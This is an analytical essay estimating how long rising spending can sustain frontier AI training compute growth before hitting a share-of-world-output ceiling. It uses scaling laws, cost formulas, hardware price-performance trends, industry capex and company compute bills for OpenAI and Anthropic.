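# How long spending can keep driving AI compute growth: counting the doublings left before a share-of-output ceiling

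## How do you count the doublings left?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. The frontier is the few largest or most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to the summary figure Epoch AI recommended in 2024. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020.

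Computer chips also improve every year, but much more slowly, and developers have made up the difference with money. Spending that multiplies each year takes a rising share of world output, because the world economy grows by only a few per cent a year. That share must stop rising at some point, so the question is how many more times it can double and how long the doublings will take. Carey (2018) framed the question this way in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and named three numbers needed to answer it: how fast the cost of the largest experiments grows, what they cost now, and the most that anyone could spend on one. The answer also depends on how fast the economy grows.

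### Why developers keep enlarging training

A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls as training compute rises, and it falls along a power law: each doubling of compute cuts it by a constant factor, as the software news site InfoQ (2022) summarised the research. More exact versions of the law add a floor. For an interactive forecasting model published in 2023, Epoch AI used the version that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the year before:

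L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28, so doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 21%, and doubling the text shrinks the third by 18%. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling both takes four times the compute. A fourfold increase, about one year's growth at the frontier, removes about a fifth of the loss that scale can remove, and another fourfold increase removes about a fifth of what remains.

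Compute grows exponentially because each equal step of improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The steps look small when measured as loss, but they have accompanied large changes in ability, from the rudimentary text of GPT-2 in 2019 to the problem-solving of GPT-4 in 2023. They have also been predictable, which gives developers a reason to pay for larger runs because they can forecast the benefit beforehand. Epoch AI explained the companies' aggressive expansion this way. Compute grew fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold a year at its peak), solar capacity in the 2000s (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold).

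### Cheaper computing and more money

Training compute equals spending on computing multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI lists three sources of the growth so far: more chips working in parallel, longer training, and more powerful and cost-effective chips. More chips and longer training both increase spending because they use more chip-hours. Better chips raise price-performance, which is the number of FLOP per dollar. The hardware gain is the yearly growth factor of price-performance.

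The conversion between operations and dollars takes one line. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, wrote it as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip they took a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with utilisation mostly between 15% and 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, values inside those ranges, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run the size of GPT-4's costs about $45 million. Anything that raises utilisation lowers the cost as surely as a cheaper chip does, though the usual measures of hardware gain look only at the chip.

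### Three sums that people confuse

"The cost of AI compute" can mean at least three amounts of money, which differ from one another by factors of ten or more.

The smallest is the amortised cost of one training run. Chips outlive the run that they were bought for, so it makes sense to charge the run with only part of their price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, did this by letting hardware lose value at the rate at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar. On their figures a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. The run then bears the value that the chips lose while it occupies them:

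amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. A hundred-day run on new chips is charged about 9% of their purchase price, and a run on older chips is charged less. For GPT-4, the method gives a cost of $40 million, including energy, while the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. Both figures are correct, and Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised one for studying the economics of training and deploying models over time, and the acquisition one for judging who can afford to enter the business and what they stand to lose. Pricing the same runs at public cloud rental rates gives roughly twice the amortised figure.

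A developer's yearly compute bill is larger than the cost of the final training runs for the models it releases. The developer also tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data, trains models it never releases, and serves finished models to users, which the industry calls inference. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, excluding inference, and only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

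The industry's yearly capital expenditure, or capex, is the largest of the three. It is the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected total AI capex to reach a yearly rate approaching $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Buyers pay this money upfront, but, as Epoch AI points out, accounting rules charge it against profits over the life of the asset, as depreciation.

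These sums overlap, so adding them together would count the same spending more than once. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in Amazon's capex in the year it pays. The rent appears in Anthropic's compute bill over the following years, and part of the chips' value appears in the amortised cost of any model trained on them.

The amortised cost of a training run and the cost of acquiring its hardware can also grow at different speeds. If a developer trains for longer on the same chips, compute and amortised cost rise, but the developer spends no more on hardware. Cottier and colleagues correct for this. They found that amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year while training times grew 1.2-fold, which implies that the cost of acquiring the hardware for a run only doubled each year. (Their direct estimate from purchase prices, based on a somewhat different set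 of models, was 2.5-fold.) The length of a run is limited because its methods eventually go out of date, and Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year unlikely.

The count should use the same measure of spending throughout. If the ceiling is what a government might pay for a single run, the starting sum should be the cost of a single run, and if the ceiling is the investment that capital markets will fund, the starting sum should be capex. The growth rate has to come from the same series as the starting sum.

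### From growth rates to doublings and years

Write c for the yearly growth factor of compute and h for the hardware gain. If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year and compute grows c-fold, then spending has to grow by

s = c / h

The economy grows too, by a factor g. Spending as a share of output therefore grows by

k = s / g

After t years the share is its present value times k^t. The count ends when this equals the ceiling, the largest share assumed to be possible. Solving for t means taking logarithms, and the choice of base decides the unit of the answer. Base 2 counts doublings:

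doublings left = log₂(ceiling share / present share)

Natural logarithms, divided by the yearly growth of the share, give time:

years left = ln(ceiling share / present share) / ln k

One doubling takes ln 2 / ln k years.

If compute grows fourfold a year, the hardware gain is 1.49 and output grows 3% a year, then spending growth s is 4 / 1.49, or about 2.68. Share growth k is 2.68 / 1.03, or about 2.61. At that rate the share doubles every 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. The hardware gain is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023, and the other two inputs are round numbers.

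Suppose, for illustration, that spending is 0.1% of world output and the ceiling is 1.6%. The ceiling is 16 times the current share, so reaching it takes four doublings, or 2.9 years. The share would be 0.26% after one year, 0.68% after two, and 1.77% after three, which is past the ceiling. Nine months before reaching the ceiling, the share would still be less than half of it, so a share that looks small is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. By the time the share had risen 16-fold, spending in dollars would have risen 17-fold, because the economy would also have grown by 9%.

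Once the share can rise no further, spending grows only as fast as output, and compute grows about 1.53-fold a year (1.49 from hardware gains × 1.03 from output growth). This slowdown is called the reversion, after the "reversion date" to which Epoch AI's 2022 projections of training compute assigned probabilities. After reversion, compute takes more than three years to grow as much as it used to in one. The count gives the latest possible date for reversion under the assumed ceiling. As Carey noted of the 2018 figures, the trend may stop sooner for other reasons, for instance if AI research proves less economically useful than people expect.

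The formula works for any share. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 and had been adding capacity faster than everyone else. Suppose they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year and can double 2.3 times before it reaches 100%, which takes 5.6 years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's stock. The size of the industry can therefore limit a company's compute spending before the size of the economy does.

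### Real or nominal, but the same for both

The formulas work with either real growth rates, which exclude inflation, or nominal ones, which include it, as long as spending and output are treated the same way. Epoch AI measures the hardware gain of 1.49 in constant 2025 dollars, so the 3% output growth must also be real. With 3% inflation, the nominal hardware gain would be about 1.45, because each year's dollar is worth a little less, and nominal output growth would be about 6%. Inflation cancels out, so k is still 2.61.

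Mixing real and nominal figures makes little difference at present growth rates. Combining a real hardware gain with nominal output growth would lower k from 2.61 to 2.53 and add less than a month to the time the share needs to grow tenfold. The same mistake matters much more for slow trends. If a share rises 3% a year, subtracting 3% inflation from spending growth but not from output growth makes the share look constant, as if the trend could continue indefinitely.

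### What an error in each input does

The ceiling is the least certain number in the calculation, but it affects the answer only through its logarithm. At a k of 2.61, doubling the ceiling adds 8.7 months, and raising it tenfold adds ln 10 / ln 2.61 = 2.4 years, whether the original answer was two years or ten. Two people who expect the world to devote 1% and 10% of its output to AI would therefore date the end of the trend only 2.4 years apart.

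Carey's numbers show the same effect at an even faster pace. The 2018 count started from an experiment costing about $10 million and allowed either $20 billion, roughly the research budget of the largest technology companies, or $200 billion, about 1% of US output. Costs were then rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the government's tenfold larger purse kept the trend going for only that much longer. (One of Carey's footnotes enters 0.969, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, where the formula needs tenfold rises per year. With the correction the range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which hardly affects the conclusion.)

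An error in the starting sum shifts the limit by as much as an error of the same factor in the ceiling, but in the opposite direction. Confusing different measures of spending can therefore move the limit by years. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which $500 million went to final training runs. Starting from the smaller figure instead of the larger places the limit 2.4 years too late. Using GPT-4's amortised cost instead of the price of its hardware understates the starting sum twentyfold and places the limit 3.1 years too late.

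Errors in the growth rate instead scale the whole answer, because ln k is in the denominator. In the example with four doublings, compute growing threefold a year instead of fourfold would lengthen the time left from 2.9 years to 4.1, and fivefold growth would shorten it to 2.3. Output growth has little effect at this speed, and raising it from 3% to 5% a year would add only about three weeks. That is why *AI and Compute*, a 2022 analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, could vary its assumptions widely without changing its conclusion. Its extrapolated costs still became unsustainable before the end of the decade with US output growing anywhere from 2% to 5% a year, and with computing per dollar doubling every four years or even every two.

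The slower the share grows, the more the growth rate matters:

| Yearly growth of the share (k) | Years per doubling | Years per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| 2.00 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.50 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 1.10 | 7.3 | 24 |
| 1.01 | 70 | 231 |

As k approaches 1, ln k approaches zero and the number of years left grows without limit. At exactly 1, spending grows as fast as the economy and never reaches the ceiling; below 1, its share of output falls. In the worked example, k would equal 1 if compute grew 1.53-fold a year, the rate that cheaper hardware and economic growth supply by themselves. Only growth above that rate uses up doublings. Faster economic growth could also bring k down to 1, but here output would have to multiply 2.68-fold every year to match spending. For the steeper trend of 2018, Carey estimated that output would have to grow tenfold a year or more, and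 thought that only massive economic gains from some extremely powerful AI could make that happen.

### A gradual limit in place of a hard stop

So far spending has risen at full speed up to the ceiling and then turned a sharp corner. Real budgets would probably tighten earlier. In its 2022 projections, Epoch AI rounded off the corner by date: growth was a weighted blend of the fast recent trend and the slower historical one, and the weight moved towards the slower trend as the years passed. The interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 ties the slowdown to the limit itself, through a capping function:

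κ(v, l) = l (1 − exp(−v/l))

Here v is the spending that the trend would produce if nothing held it back. The limit l, in dollars, is the largest possible share of world output multiplied by that year's output, so it rises as the economy grows. The share applies to the cost of one training run, and the model draws it from a wide probability distribution. exp(−v/l) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −v/l, and κ is what developers actually spend.

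When v is small compared with l, the function returns nearly v. For example, if unrestrained spending is 10% of the limit, actual spending is 9.5% of it. Actual spending reaches 63% of the limit when v equals l and 95% when v is three times l, but it never exceeds the limit, however large v gets.

The effect on growth shows up if one starts at a tenth of the limit and applies the rates of the worked example, with unrestrained spending gaining on the limit by a factor of 2.61 each year:

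| Year | Unrestrained spending, % of limit | Actual spending, % of limit | Compute growth over the year | Same, with a hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | | |
| 1 | 26 | 23 | 3.7-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 2 | 68 | 49 | 3.3-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 3 | 177 | 83 | 2.6-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 4 | 461 | 99 | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 1,203 | nearly 100 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |

With a hard stop, the trend ends abruptly after 2.4 years. Under the capping function, compute growth has already slowed to 3.3-fold in the second year, when spending is still at or below half of the limit, and it doesn't settle near 1.5-fold until the fifth year. The last doubling of spending, from 49% to 99% of the limit, takes two years instead of 8.7 months. Someone tracking only compute would struggle to tell when the old trend had ended, and could easily mistake the second-year dip for noise.

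Epoch AI uses the curve to keep v no higher than l, and does not derive it from investors' behaviour. Capped spending can only rise as long as the economy grows, so the curve excludes the plausible case in which investors spend more than they can sustain and then cut back.

The function also needs the right starting value. The 2023 model sets the initial v to present spending. This did no harm when the largest run cost about $60 million in a world economy of $117 trillion, because κ and v are practically equal when spending is that far below any plausible limit. But if spending is already half of the limit l, using it as v makes the function return 39% of the limit, so the forecast starts about a fifth below actual spending. Inverting the function gives the correct starting value, v = −l × ln(1 − present spending / l), which is 0.69 times l when spending is half of the limit.

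## How fast is spending growing once hardware gains are subtracted?

The cost of the largest training runs is growing about 3.4-fold a year. That figure comes from two entries on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard: fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 and a 1.49-fold yearly hardware gain since 2023. Dividing the first by the second (a subtraction on a logarithmic scale) gives 3.36. The dashboard's separate figure for training cost growth is close, at 3.5-fold a year. The dashboard also shows the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter growing much more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

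### Training compute

Epoch AI measures the compute trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for language models that were among the five largest when released. Its 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year.

The result depends on which models count as the frontier. In 2024 Epoch AI looked at the ten largest models of any kind and found that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018. That left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3-fold, because they raise the starting point. Among language models alone, compute for the ten largest grew 5.0-fold a year from mid-2020, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.3. The change from "four- to fivefold" in 2024 to "fivefold" in 2026 is not a sign of acceleration, because the newer figure covers only language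 models, whose compute was already growing fivefold a year.

### Training cost

Cottier and colleagues found that amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). This is the best-documented estimate of cost growth, and it is lower than the dashboard's. It is based on 142 hardware prices and 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute at its release. The costs include servers, networking and energy as well as chips.

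Other estimates of the growth rate were somewhat higher. Costs grew 2.6-fold a year when calculated from cloud rental prices, and 2.9-fold when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, whose cost they had to infer because Google did not sell them. The cost of any single run is uncertain by a factor of three to five. The growth rate is more certain because an error that affects every year's costs by the same factor does not change it.

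Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, estimated growth equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models, and the dashboard now shows 3.5-fold. Spending may have sped up, but the choice of period probably explains part of the rise. Cottier and colleagues' series includes AlphaGo Zero, which cost $600,000 in 2017. Costs grew only 2.2-fold a year between that model and GPT-4, which cost $40 million in 2023. A trend that starts in 2020 has no such expensive early point to lower its growth rate.

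There is also some evidence that growth has slowed since GPT-4. The writer Dror Poleg charts the most expensive known training run, using Epoch AI's estimates. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost after inflation, or about one doubling a year. But the chart leaves out runs whose cost no one has been able to estimate, so an expensive run that its developer kept quiet about would be missing.

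### The hardware gain comes in steps

Epoch AI calculates the hardware gain from sales of 24 types of AI chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the peak performance of the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth in performance per dollar is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Hardly any of this gain came in the first half of the period. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, because most of the money went on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, and the H100's price fell just slightly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation. The first of these chips offered about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and a later version 2.3 times as much. Blackwell's share of the spending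 that Epoch AI tracked rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later, and average performance per dollar grew at roughly one doubling a year.

A growth rate fitted to one large step depends on where the series begins and ends. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years.

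Older estimates of hardware gains were lower. Cottier and colleagues assumed a gain of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 38%, which an earlier study had measured for calculations at 32-bit precision. As recently as May 2026, Epoch AI was using a historical rate of about 30%. At that rate, spending would have to grow 3.8-fold a year, instead of 3.4-fold, for compute to grow fivefold.

The 49% may overstate the gain for a complete training cluster because it covers only the price of the chip module. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server took 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. If computing per dollar improved by 49% a year for the chips but by 30% for everything else, the whole system would improve by about 38% a year.

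Two other features of the measure work in the opposite direction. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations at half the precision. But a developer who moves training to a lower precision gets more operations per dollar, and the usual counts of training compute include all of them. The measure also depends on who makes the chips, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. Average performance per dollar can therefore rise when buyers switch suppliers, even if no chip improves. Such a switch may be under way. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in them in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's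 *AI chips* page.

### Do the figures fit together?

If compute grows fivefold and cost 3.5-fold, the implied hardware gain is 5 / 3.5, or 1.43. This falls within the interval of 1.36 to 1.66 that Epoch AI estimated from chip sales. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of a run's cost and compute often use the same chip counts and hours, and the sales data begin three years later than the compute trend.

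Capital expenditure offers a more independent check. The hyperscalers have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Combined with a 49% annual hardware gain, that implies growth of 1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53 times a year, almost exactly the measured growth in the computing power of chips sold. Company accounts are in nominal dollars, and using the nominal hardware gain of 45% lowers the result only to 2.47. The older gain of 30% would give 2.2, which is too low. The newer hardware figure therefore fits the recent past better, although capex also pays for buildings and power equipment, whose costs need not follow those of chips.

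The 2.5-fold rate applies to the period since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

### When computing gets dearer

The sales data end in 2025, and prices have risen since then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year rental contracts for the H100, now an old chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less time on the same chip. In September, the cloud company Nebius announced price increases of 17% to 21% for on-demand use of Nvidia chips, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost.

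Other figures overstate the increase. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median on-demand price for the newest chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of that rise probably reflects better chips joining the list, since Blackwell chips were only just coming onto the market at the start of the period. For the middle group, which includes the H100, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for the oldest chips it fell.

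Strong demand is one cause. Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were most likely responsible for the tight supply in 2026. Memory is another cause. AI chips need large amounts of fast "high-bandwidth" memory, and Venkat Somala found in one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging limited chip production in 2025. Because of memory prices, servers with Nvidia's AI chips will cost the company's biggest customers over 15% more from early 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*).

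If prices rise 15% in a year, a 49% hardware gain shrinks to 30% (1.49 / 1.15). Spending would then have to grow 3.9-fold instead of 3.4-fold to keep compute growing fivefold. A 38% price rise, like that in H100 rents, would leave a gain of just 8%, and spending would have to grow 4.6-fold. Price rises of this kind could cancel the hardware gain for a year, and computing would become more expensive if no new generation of hardware arrived in the meantime.

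A one-time, permanent price increase has little effect on the count of doublings left. An increase of 15% uses up about six weeks of growth at the central rate. Only prices that keep rising year after year would permanently lower the hardware gain. Higher rent for a given chip raises costs for a developer such as Anthropic but doesn't change the industry's capex, because the extra money goes to the chip's owner. More expensive memory raises both the developer's costs and the industry's capex.

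### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Using more chips has probably contributed the most to compute growth since 2018, ahead of longer training runs and better chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

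Chips also became more expensive as they improved. Dividing cost growth by the growth in the number of chips shows that hardware cost per chip rose about 19% a year. Computing per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 / 1.9, or about 32% a year, much less than the 60% improvement in each chip. Using the improvement per chip as the hardware gain would badly underestimate how fast spending has to grow.

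Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs grew about 1.4 times longer each year, while compute grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the compute growth to longer runs, but on a logarithmic scale a factor of 1.4 accounts for only about a fifth of a 4.8-fold increase.

Multiplying the three factors, 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4, gives 3.6, short of 4.8. Part of the gap exists because company-owned supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than the rest, and because developers trained several recent models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on more than one cluster at once. Some of it is probably noise, since only 19 of the models in Epoch AI's analysis had known training times.

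Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because their methods go out of date. Epoch AI found that frontier runs would reach a practical maximum of one year around March 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs could stop growing sooner, since competition to release products favours short runs and the most aggressive scenario in an earlier Epoch AI analysis implies that no run should last more than six months. If developers accepted three-year runs, the date would move to 2031.

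Once runs stop getting longer, developers have to increase hardware spending faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. While runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, fivefold compute growth requires the computing power used in a run to grow 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4). With a hardware gain of 1.49, the purchase cost of that hardware grows 2.4-fold. When runs stop lengthening, computing power has to grow fivefold and its purchase cost 3.4-fold. If spending kept growing 2.4-fold, compute growth would drop to 3.6-fold a year.

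The amortised cost of a run grows about 3.4-fold a year in both cases, so only a count of doublings that starts from hardware purchases would show the extra strain.

### How well is the fivefold trend known?

Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had little information on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by November 2026 would have been about 8.5 times as large, at more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Public data don't show whether the trend has slowed or a developer has trained such a model without disclosing its size.

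Evidence on capacity suggests that training compute can grow somewhat less than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, based on the company's disclosures of its total electrical capacity. No other frontier developer has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs at such sites also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, training compute could grow 4.6-fold a year. Developers could exceed that rate for a while by giving the largest run a bigger share of their chips. They have room to do so, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending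 in 2024.

Fivefold growth is therefore a fair description of 2020 to early 2025 and a plausible guess for the time since. For counting doublings, three values of spending growth cover most of the uncertainty. The last two columns assume that world output grows 3% a year:

| | Compute growth | Hardware gain | Spending growth (s) | Months for the share to double | Years for the share to grow tenfold |
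|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 1.66 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Central | 5 | 1.49 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| High | 6 | 1.49 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 1.7 |

The low value combines the bottom of the compute interval with the top of the hardware interval, and it equals the growth Cottier and colleagues measured. The high value is also close to the spending growth needed for fivefold compute growth if hardware improved by only 30% a year. The 2.7 from the earlier worked example lies between the low and central values.

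These values apply to the cost of a training run. A developer's total compute bill can grow at a different rate, and OpenAI's commitments for 2026 imply that its bill will roughly triple. The industry's capex has a measured growth rate of 1.7-fold a year, which doubles its share of output in about a year and a half. The rates for runs and for the industry cannot both last, because if the cost of the largest run grows 3.4-fold a year and the industry's investment grows 1.7-fold, the run's cost doubles every year relative to that investment.

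## How large is the spending already, against company revenue and world output?

Anthropic and OpenAI each spend the equivalent of 0.03% to 0.04% of world output on compute. The largest known training run cost about a hundredth of that. The industry's capex is nearly 0.8% of world output, more than twenty times what either company spends on compute. The International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* puts world output in 2026 at about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates.

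The IMF has barely changed its growth forecast since then. In October it forecast real growth of 3.1% for 2026, up from 3.0% in July (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*), a difference of about $0.1 trillion in output. The choice of exchange rate matters far more. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, the IMF puts 2026 output at $222.8 trillion, which would make every share in this section 43% smaller. Market exchange rates suit the count better because developers pay for chips in dollars at world prices.

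Only capex is strictly part of output, because it is investment. The rent a developer pays for chips is a business expense, like an airline's fuel, so its "share" of output only compares the size of the rent with the size of output.

### One training run

The record run on Poleg's chart, at roughly ten times GPT-4's $40 million, cost about $400 million in 2023 prices.

Estimating the cost from compute gives a similar answer. Denain and Wu's formula gives 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost $1.1 billion at rental prices, or about $550 million amortised. Half a billion dollars is a reasonable round figure for the largest known run, though the formula's ranges for utilisation and chip prices allow $0.3 billion to $1.4 billion.

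Developers have probably done more expensive training runs since Grok 4's release in July 2025. If the cost of the largest run has kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it had reached about $2.5 billion by November 2026. A developer could easily afford that. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it takes in half a billion dollars in less than three days and $2.5 billion in about two weeks.

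These figures leave out staff and all research computing other than final training runs, including failed runs. That other computing cost OpenAI nine times as much as its final training runs in 2024. Staff costs equalled 34% of research computing costs at Minimax and 39% at Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the accounts the two Chinese developers had to publish when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. If these proportions held at the frontier, a developer that spent half a billion dollars on final training would spend nearly $7 billion on research in total.

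### One company's compute bill

Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill has risen from 0.0004% of world output to 0.032%, more than six doublings in about three years. The largest known training run now takes about the same share of world output as Anthropic's entire compute bill did in 2023.

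OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, or 0.04% of world output, up from about $16 billion in 2025. If both companies' spending keeps growing at the same rates, Anthropic's will overtake OpenAI's in about a year.

Whether revenue is keeping up depends on the company:

| Company and period | Compute spending ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
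|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.3 | 1.2 | $2.01 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | about 2.1 | 1.4 | about $1.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.9 | 16.3 | $0.55 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly 10 | 17.0 | about $0.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 16 | 13.1 | about $1.20 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about 50 (planned) | about 40 (August rate) | about $1.25 |

Anthropic's half-year figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its spending for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 382% increase over the next twelve months reported in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

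Anthropic's compute spending has fallen steeply relative to its revenue. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its compute spending grew almost fivefold, faster than its long-run trend, but its revenue grew twelvefold. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in 2025 just to serve models to users. A year later, its total compute spending, including research, was slightly less than that per dollar of revenue.

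Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue fell from about 0.63 in the first quarter of 2026 to 0.52 in the second, then rose to 0.58 in the third. Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, and together these figures match the half-year total in the prospectus. Revenue in those quarters was $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion.

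Prices explain some of that rise. Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term contracts. Anthropic told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but didn't say how much more. If the same compute would have cost a third less under long-term contracts, for example, the ratio would have been about 0.49, continuing its earlier fall. One of Anthropic's rental deals, for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, costs up to $15 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI's total compute bill in 2025. Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan notes.

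Compute spending and revenue are growing so fast that the ratio between them needs to use figures from the same months. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Dividing the third quarter's $40 billion annual rate of spending by that figure gives 0.49, which makes the ratio look better than it is because compute spending has probably risen since the third quarter too.

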